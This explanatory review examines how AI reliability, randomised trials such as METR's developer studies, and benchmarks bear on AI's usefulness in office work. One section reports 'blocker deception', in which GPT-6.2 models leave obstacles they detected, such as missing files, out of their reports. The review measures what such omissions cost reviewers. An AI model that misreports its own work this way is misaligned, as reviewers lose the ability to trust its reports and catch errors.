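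The split of GPT-5's tasks into thirds also helps determine when to stop retrying. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. After one failure, there is a two-in-three chance that it never completes the task, so a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of working. That is below the 27% break-even rate, so she should do the task herself or change the instructions. If every attempt were independent, the second would have a 50% chance of working, and she should try again.

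The AI could make the prediction for her by giving its confidence in each answer. Good confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also discriminate, meaning that successes get higher scores than failures. An agent that succeeds half the time and reports 50% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help her decide which drafts to read.

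### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties, along with consistency and robustness to small changes, for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

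Accuracy rose a lot over the period and overall reliability only a little. The reliability scores improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The separate results are more useful than the average:

- Outcomes still varied between attempts at the same task, even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request.
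- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.
- The newest models broke rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

For hybrid work, discrimination is probably the most important of these, because it would let a reviewer skip the drafts most likely to be bad. Sensitivity to wording is simpler to remedy, because an analyst who finds a request that works can save it and reuse it each month.

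These scores try to separate reliability from accuracy, so users may see fewer failures even if the scores stay flat. If a model's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, it fails a quarter as often, even if nobody can predict the remaining failures any better. A reviewer benefits directly from the extra accuracy, but a company that wants to stop reviewing benefits much less, because it needs to know which outputs are safe to release. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and includes no models from autumn 2026.

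In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster rate and longer on a slower trend. Unreliability accounts for only part of the gap. Work inside a company is also messier than METR's tasks, and Naam's estimates add error by converting scores from a separate index into METR's units. The comparison is still a good reason not to apply METR's 80% horizon directly to office work.

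Individual users may also find a stronger model harder to rely on. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. This is one commentator's judgment, but a benchmark with precise instructions would miss this kind of failure.

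### Obstacles missing from the AI's report

A reviewer also relies on the AI's report of its own work. In November 2026, OpenAI tested for "blocker deception", in which a model hits an obstacle, such as a missing file, and leaves it out of its report (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to omit obstacles they had detected.

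Suppose the sales figures for five stores fail to load while an agent is writing an analyst's monthly report. If the agent notes this at the top of the draft, she finds the file and has the totals corrected. If it doesn't, the totals are too low but the charts look normal. Once she has missed an error like this, she has to check every month that all the data arrived, including the months when nothing went wrong.

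In GDPval's terms, suppose one draft in five has a gap of this kind, and that tracing and fixing it takes 45 minutes on top of the normal review. If the AI always reports the gaps, they add nine minutes to the average task, and a professional whose AI succeeds half the time is 1.26 times as fast as she would be without it. If the AI might not report them, and she spends the 45 minutes on every draft to be safe, she is only 1.13 times as fast, and the break-even success rate rises from 27% to 38%. An extra 93 minutes per draft would cancel the saving. She could skip the search, but then she would miss more bad drafts.

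A more capable model can therefore need more review than the one it replaces. The problem seems at least partly fixable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Users of other tools can ask for a list of missing files and failed steps with every draft, though a model that leaves an obstacle out of the draft may also leave it out of the list. An automatic software log doesn't have that weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging agents on everything they do during a task as well as on the final result. A record of those actions would also let the analyst search for failed database queries in a minute or two before she reads the draft.

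## What happens when people are tested working with AI?

An experiment can measure both the time people spend working with AI and the errors they miss. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, the fastest workers might also be the ones who use AI the most, and their speed would look like an effect of AI. Researchers call the change in speed or quality that AI causes "uplift".

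### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known trial of knowledge workers took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, with 758 consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, covers the whole trial, half of which Lijo used in the earlier estimate of the cost of missed errors. Each consultant first did a task without AI to measure their starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training materials on how to use it. To encourage effort, the firm praised the top 20% to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus.

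About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 small tasks, such as dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this task to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss their importance, as the supermarket analyst's AI missed the store closure.

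| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: graders' rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work on the shoe tasks. On the brand task, it made them faster but more often wrong, yet graders found their recommendations more coherent. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have trusted the less accurate group. The consultants who used GPT-4 with training did worst, with 60% answering correctly compared with 70.6% of those who used it without training. With about 120 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

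Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier". Both sets of tasks resembled the consultants' normal work, and the consultants couldn't easily tell which side of the boundary each set was on. But the researchers chose one set for each side, so the trial doesn't show what share of a consultant's work GPT-4 would have improved.

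### Who gained from the early models

The consultants who did worst on the first task gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks, although the stronger half also gained. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare this with results from other occupations. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found gains mainly among less skilled workers and almost none among the most skilled. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI greatly helped the weakest students on law school exams, while the strongest did worse with it. By contrast, Otis and colleagues found that AI advice helped high-performing small business owners in Kenya and harmed low-performing ones. The results may differ because a support worker can pass on a good answer almost unchanged, while a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business.

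The usual pattern makes sense if usefulness depends on what the person could do alone. A draft of average quality is better than what a beginner would write, but it's a nuisance to an expert. So AI can become useful to newer people in an occupation well before it helps experienced ones.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the control group on three tasks, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, the researchers found no evidence that these consultants were better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

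Early trials with programmers also looked encouraging. Peng and colleagues measured a 56% speedup, and Paradis and colleagues measured 21%. But Peng's task was to write a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests the programmers could see. This task was unusually well-defined, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Other researchers studied programmers at their normal work and found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. But they measured output by counting lines of code or submitted changes, and a programmer can raise these counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

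### METR's 2025 trial

In a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by dividing the work differently. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

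When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models for programming at the time.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted on average that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. METR estimated that the task had taken 119 minutes with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting 61 minutes and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 62.

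The estimated 19% slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing simple averages gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but by chance the AI group got slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own predictions. Becker and colleagues corrected for this in the 19% estimate.

### Why the developers were slower

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

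A 44% acceptance rate would be above GDPval's break-even success rate of 27%, but a suggestion is usually only part of a task, and these developers could write the code quickly themselves. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of work they knew best. They also said that the AI lacked information about their projects' unwritten conventions, which a developer has learned after five years but would need a long time to explain. As Becker and colleagues point out, the results are consistent with AI speeding up people who are new to the code or starting a new project.

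Inexperience with Cursor and better code explain the slowdown less well. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before the study about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so the extra time didn't obviously improve the work.

The developers' mistaken belief may have been part of the cause. They were free to ignore the AI, so a developer who knew it was wasting time could have switched it off and lost almost nothing. Their predictions correlated fairly well with the real times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks would be long and misjudged mainly how AI would affect their speed. Some also found working with AI less of an effort, and may have assumed it was faster too, or thought the comfort was worth the extra time.

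Sixteen people are too few to establish how AI affected developers in general. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalysed the data, assuming that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a true average slowdown at 66% to 79%, and found that a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that AI changed task time by anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger. Even at the low end of METR's interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, while the developers thought it had made them 20% shorter.

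### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The design was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

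For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

These figures are easy to misread, because METR writes the first one as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. In the follow-up, the estimate for the original group changed from a slowdown of 19% to a time saving of about the same size, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

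METR (2026) considers the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much developers had sped up, mainly because of selection effects. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the people who expected the most from AI were the least likely to join. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

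Leaving out a few tasks like that can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial measures a saving of 4% instead of about half. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved.

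Some developers also didn't finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks when working without AI, the recorded times make work without AI look faster than it is. Agents made time difficult to record, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. A few developers said they produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks.

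For these reasons METR thinks the measured savings are probably a lower bound. Its staff also believe, partly from talking to the participants, that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. They are probably right, but the first trial gives some reason to distrust the participants' impressions. The two trials' intervals also overlap slightly, so a constant slowdown of 5% would be compatible with both.

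### Trials in 2026 outside software development

*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a trial with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. Each worked with or without generative AI on three tasks: acquiring knowledge, packaging it for others to use, and creating something new. AI made people more efficient at all three. Quality rose for packaging and creation but fell for acquisition.

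This is close to the pattern in the consulting trial, although Klier's participants did ordinary tasks instead of one chosen to mislead the AI. AI also narrowed quality differences between participants on packaging and creation, mostly by helping the weaker ones, but widened them on acquisition. If the same holds for the supermarket analyst, she should trust AI to write up an explanation of the sales figures sooner than she trusts it to find one, even though timing her would show a gain on both tasks.

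Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, ran a larger trial to test whether AI lets people do work they have never learned. They randomly chose which of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools could use AI. Some tasks came from the apprentices' curriculum and others deliberately went beyond it. On the tasks beyond their training, AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gains tended to be largest where apprentices without AI did worst, and apprentices who knew more about AI generally benefited more.

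The apprentices with AI understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards than those without it, so they hadn't copied answers without taking anything in. Together with the trial by Wiles and colleagues, this is good evidence that AI can help people produce work they couldn't have produced alone, a benefit that timing tasks doesn't measure. An employer still has to find someone able to check the work, because an apprentice who can't do a task unaided may also be unable to spot the AI's mistakes.

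### Comparing one AI with another

METR's pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem that people refuse to work without AI, because everyone in it had AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data. Each participant had eight hours of active work, not counting time when only the AI was working. The result mentioned earlier, about 4.4 hours with Fable 5 compared with eight with Opus 4.6, means the Fable 5 group was 1.8 times as fast.

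Fixing the task also prevents developers from holding back the work where AI helps most. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much faster either model made people than they would have been alone. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, people with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as they would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first group, Fable 5 still made them about 1.5 times as fast. The last case seems unlikely for this task, since the participants didn't have years of experience with the script that would have made them fast without AI.

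The task also suits AI unusually well because a computer can time the script after every change, giving people and models an immediate and exact measure of any improvement. In most office work, nobody can tell so quickly whether a change helped.

Even so, the result helps to interpret METR's trend in time horizons. The best models' 50% horizon grew about 3.3-fold between Opus 4.6 and November 2026. If Fable 5's horizon is close to the newest value, people's speed grew by a smaller factor than the horizon did. This would fit Kwa's warning that doubling the time horizon may not halve the human effort, though one task is far too little to establish a ratio between the two.

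### Has uplift grown as models improved?

The trials that measured time line up like this:

| AI | People and work | Compared with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Consultants, shoe tasks | No AI | 28% less |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Consultants, brand task | No AI | 18% less, with more wrong answers |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Experienced developers, own projects | No AI | 19% more |
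| Tools from late 2025 | Returning developers, own projects | No AI | 18% less |
| Tools from late 2025 | New developers, own projects | No AI | 4% less |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One optimisation task | Opus 4.6 | 45% less |

The trials don't show a steady rise in the time AI saves. GPT-4 saved consultants more time in 2023 than much better models saved developers in 2025, because the work and the people were so different. METR's returning developers come closest to a fair comparison over time. Their results improved a lot in less than a year, but METR trusts these results least. The November pilot is the cleanest evidence that a better model makes people faster. Together, the trials make it likely that uplift in software has grown since early 2025, but they don't give a reliable figure for its current size.

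People's own estimates are much higher. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. The reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR expects speed to rise more than value, since people may use AI for extra work that matters less.

Developers in the 2025 trial thought a task had taken 80 minutes when it had taken 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents were wrong by the same factor, they were really twice as fast, which would still be a large gain. However, nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. It may have shrunk as the gains became too large to miss, or grown as people forgot how long the work used to take. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3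 times as valuable, but METR was measuring a slowdown at about that time.

Most of these trials also measure only the time of the person using AI. METR counts the time a developer spends revising code after a colleague reviews it, but not the colleague's time. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which have no control group but do include review time. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

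### Are people with AI better than AI alone?

A person working with AI might do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for both effects in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

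To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = -0.23, interval -0.39 to -0.07).

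One experiment produced both patterns with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI helped people a great deal with hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. With birds, people knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the studies they collected. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = -0.54).

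The positive result of 0.64 is the relevant one for dating when AI becomes useful in hybrid work, because it compares people with AI to people without it. The negative result matters later, when an employer asks whether the person still improves the output. Both results mainly concern accuracy and quality, so the meta-analysis can't replace trials that measure time. A person who makes better decisions with AI but takes twice as long might not be better off.

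AI improved people's results more when it was better than they were at the task, with a *g* of 0.74 compared with people alone. As models overtake professionals on more tasks, hybrid work should therefore outperform unaided human work by a wider margin, while the person's contribution shrinks or becomes harmful. This applies mainly when the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision, as in almost all of these experiments.

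Later studies qualify the negative result more than the positive one. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as real or fake. Only 34 results came from tasks in which people created something, and on those, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever did better alone. That gain could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19, interval -0.09 to 0.48), but results were significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks. Most of what people now ask language models to do, such as drafting reports and writing code, is creation work.

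The consulting trial found a large benefit to people on such work. On the shoe tasks, the scores in the table imply a *g* of about 2.4 for consultants with GPT-4 compared with those without AI, nearly four times the average in the meta-analysis. Part of the difference arises because averaging 18 answers per consultant narrows the spread of scores, which inflates *g*. The trial also didn't test GPT-4 alone, so it can't show whether the consultants added anything.

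The brand task contradicts the pattern found with birds. The consultants were better at it than GPT-4, so by that pattern the combination should have beaten both, but it did worse than the consultants alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are usually better at knowing when to trust it. The consultants apparently weren't better at this, perhaps because GPT-4's answer was well argued and the flaw was hidden in the interview notes.

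Wiles and colleagues tested a case the meta-analysis had to leave out, where neither the person nor the AI can do the task alone. Their results suggest that the two can sometimes do it together, although a data scientist would still have done better.

In the meta-analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations from the AI significantly changed how well people worked with it. The AI systems of the time may have given confidence scores that didn't distinguish well between right and wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues see more promise in giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work this way in advance. In those experiments, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by an average effect size of about 0.22, but with only four results, the true effect could easily be zero.

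## Why is usefulness hard to measure?

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Lee put them at 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Yet the same two models met only 65% of the requirements when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. Both results can be right, because a benchmark covers only part of a job, usually the part that suits AI best.

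### What benchmarks leave out

Researchers want benchmarks they can run quickly on every new model. Anson Ho argues in an article for Epoch AI that this limits them to clean tasks with a definite end. Somebody has already decided what the task is and collected the files. By contrast, a supermarket analyst whose director asks why sales fell in March has to find out whether he means all the stores or only the ones he is visiting on Thursday.

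Much of the context she needs is in her head or spread across several programs, and agents have been far worse at operating programs through a screen than at writing code. Ho reported in February that time horizons for this kind of computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on computer use. He also found that both horizons were growing at about the same rate. If the gap has stayed the same, computer use is 19 to 24 months behind at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

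Waiting for other people also limits how much time AI can save. If store managers take three days to explain an odd figure, the report takes at least three days, however fast the AI writes. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Hong and colleagues add that companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, as a school might coach students for an exam. Many benchmarks are also designed to separate new models from old ones, so a model can score much higher than earlier ones and still fall well short of what an employer expects of a person.

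Several modest gaps can add up to a large one. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of tasks when the request contains everything it needs. If the analyst's requests are complete only 70% of the time, and her director accepts only 80% of the drafts that a benchmark would pass, her success rate is 48%. That may well disappoint her, but on GDPval's averages, AI starts to save time at a success rate of 27%, so a model that falls far short of its benchmark score could still be worth using.

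### Passing the tests and satisfying a colleague

SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, gives a model a reported fault in a real open-source project and runs automatic tests on the repair. Project maintainers would not accept many of the repairs that pass, according to a March 2026 METR note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR saw a similar gap on its own tasks, where agents' results dropped substantially when it switched from automatic grading to judging the work as a whole.

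Tests check whether a program gives the right outputs, but a maintainer also has to understand the code and change it later. She might reject a repair that passes the tests but copies two hundred lines instead of calling an existing function. Similarly, a sales report with correct totals can be less useful if it doesn't mention an important store closure until page seven.

Holistic grading is the better guide to whether AI can deliver finished work, but not always to how useful it is in hybrid work, because a colleague may reject something that takes only a few minutes to fix. In an invented example, a repair takes a programmer two hours by hand, and reviewing the AI's attempt takes 20 minutes. The attempt passes the tests 60% of the time. Half of the passing attempts are acceptable as they are, and the other half need 30 minutes of tidying.

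| How the forecaster treats the AI's attempts | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt that passes the tests is finished | 68 minutes | 52 minutes |
| The programmer redoes everything she wouldn't accept | 104 minutes | 16 minutes |
| The programmer tidies the passes and redoes the failures | 77 minutes | 43 minutes |

Here the automatic score gives the better estimate, although half of its passes are wrong. If tidying took 90 minutes instead of 30, the true saving would be 25 minutes and the holistic score would be closer. A forecaster therefore needs to know the tidying time as well as the score, but few benchmarks report how long tidying takes.

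### Epoch AI's test of its own work

The tasks in Epoch AI's test come from its staff's regular work, in five categories including graphic design and research planning. Models have to gather context and use tools, and graders apply the same requirements they would to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Hong reported the November round, which covered six models including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. This is strong evidence that excellent benchmark scores don't yet mean an employer can delegate this kind of work completely. It is much weaker evidence about hybrid work, because a model can fail the standard and still save an employee half a day.

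The time an AI draft saves depends on which requirements it misses. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours unaided and has 20 requirements, and the AI's draft meets 13 of them, or 65%. Reviewing the draft takes two hours. If every requirement takes equal work, the missing seven take three and a half hours, so the employee finishes in five and a half. If the missing seven are the hard ones and make up 80% of the work, they take eight hours, which brings the total to ten and saves no time.

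Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be meeting the easier requirements. In research planning, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A draft plan like that is of little use to a researcher who already has plenty of ideas. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but put so much into a graph that it became hard to understand, whereas a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. The designer might still have saved time by starting with the AI's version and deleting things from it.

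One fault can also spoil work that looks finished. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, correcting the limit that was set too low takes seconds, but someone then has to repeat the runs and rewrite the conclusions. An agent could do most of that once the employee noticed the problem, so she might lose an hour to reading or a day of work, depending on when she noticed.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks, on the other hand, makes AI look slightly less useful than it is. Dropping the basic charting task keeps the test difficult, but the average leaves out a task on which AI already helps. If Epoch AI keeps removing solved tasks, the score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the office's work.

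Epoch AI could measure hybrid use directly by randomly giving employees either an AI draft or a blank page and timing how long the work takes to meet the standard, including the reviewer's time. Until someone runs that trial, the 65% is compatible with a large time saving or none.

### From tasks to jobs

Even an accurate measure of time saved on a task overstates the effect on the whole job. Let *s* be the share of a job's original hours that AI speeds up, *k* the speed-up on those hours, and *c* any new checking work as a share of the original hours. Then:

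speed of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* + *c*)

If AI makes half the work in a 40-hour week three times faster, those 20 hours shrink to about seven and the other 20 stay the same. The same work now takes just under 27 hours, so the job as a whole is 1.5 times faster. Three hours of new checking would reduce the speedup to 1.35 times, and about 13 hours would cancel it. Under Amdahl's law, the job would be only twice as fast even if AI did its half instantly and perfectly.

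How much AI speeds up a whole job depends on the share of hours each task took before AI, which is easy to confuse with its share afterwards. METR (2026), in a note on the time its own staff save with AI, imagines a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI and four in meetings. If AI makes coding four times faster, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours without it, so the researcher gets 2.5 times as much done. Coding would have taken 16 of those 20 hours, or 80%. If coding had been half of the job before AI, the same fourfold speed-up would make the whole job only 1.6 times faster.

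The right answer depends on whether the extra coding was worth doing. When AI makes a task quick, people do it even if they would never have spent a day on it before. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. In a small sample of METR's own code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time one person would have needed without AI. If that share of the imaginary researcher's coding were worthless, his 2.5 would fall to about 1.6. It was presumably worth something, so the true figure would be between 1.6 and 2.5.

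Suppose the supermarket analyst spends an hour with an AI building an interactive map of yoghurt sales that would have taken her ten hours by hand. A researcher timing the task would record a tenfold speed-up. But if the map is worth only half an hour of her time, she has lost half an hour.

The error can also go the other way, when AI lets people do valuable work they couldn't have done alone. METR therefore prefers to ask people how much more valuable their work has become, although it acknowledges that this is harder to answer than a question about speed.

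### Surveys, output counts and usage records

Researchers have several ways to estimate what AI does for people in their normal jobs, and each has a likely bias:

| Method | Main problem | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | People misjudge how long the work would have taken, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer | Too high |
| Counts of output | Verbose code and low-value extras count in full | Too high |
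| Usage records | They leave out work done without AI and often miss checking | Too high |
| Randomised trials | People hold back the tasks on which AI helps most | Too low for recent tools |
| Company results | Gains can take years to appear, and other changes affect the same figures | Often too low at first |

Surveys are cheap and can reach many occupations. But METR's survey of 349 technical workers got replies from only about 2% of the people emailed, and about 70% of participants were paid. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. Knowing about the developers who had wrongly believed that AI made them faster may have made the staff more realistic or too cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two measures. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the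 gain.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. An engineer asked how much faster AI makes her could imagine doing this month's tasks by hand, or doing the tasks she would have chosen without AI. The first reading gives a higher number, because this month's tasks include some she did only because they took little effort with AI. METR thinks that people answering Anthropic's staff surveys may have used the first reading. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one such survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

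Counting output avoids relying on memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what this implied for a researcher's total output. In every model, total output more than doubled, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

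Epoch AI tried to account for the difficulty of the work when it studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' active days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only about two of 101 days, so the next quarter's 0.7% is a more reliable baseline.

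No engineer could do 24 hours of work in a day alone, so the rise suggests that AI is contributing substantially. But Epoch AI assigned work to the days on which people saved changes, so an engineer who worked for three days and saved once could appear to have done it all in one day. The judges' estimates also varied, with the highest of the three typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

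Usage records show what people ask AI to do and how long they spend on it. In a February note, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person spent with the agent.

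The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. METR regards this as a soft upper bound on the true gain, with good reason. GPT-5's time estimates were usually longer than people's in the 34 cases METR checked. When several staff members estimated their own speed-ups, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. METR also counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message, so it could miss half an hour spent reading the AI's code and credit the person with a saving that the review had used up.

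The person with the largest apparent time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, or it may mostly produce extra work of lower value. The transcripts don't show which, because they don't record what anyone did with the results.

Anthropic has used similar records for a broader study of what people do with Claude Code. An AI model read each session and sorted it into one of nine kinds of work. Operating software made up 17% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, and producing analysis or prose 13%. Anthropic checked these labels against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. The labels are good evidence of what people use the agent for, but a session in which someone accepts an excellent fix can have the same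 label and log entries as one in which she deletes the fix the next morning.

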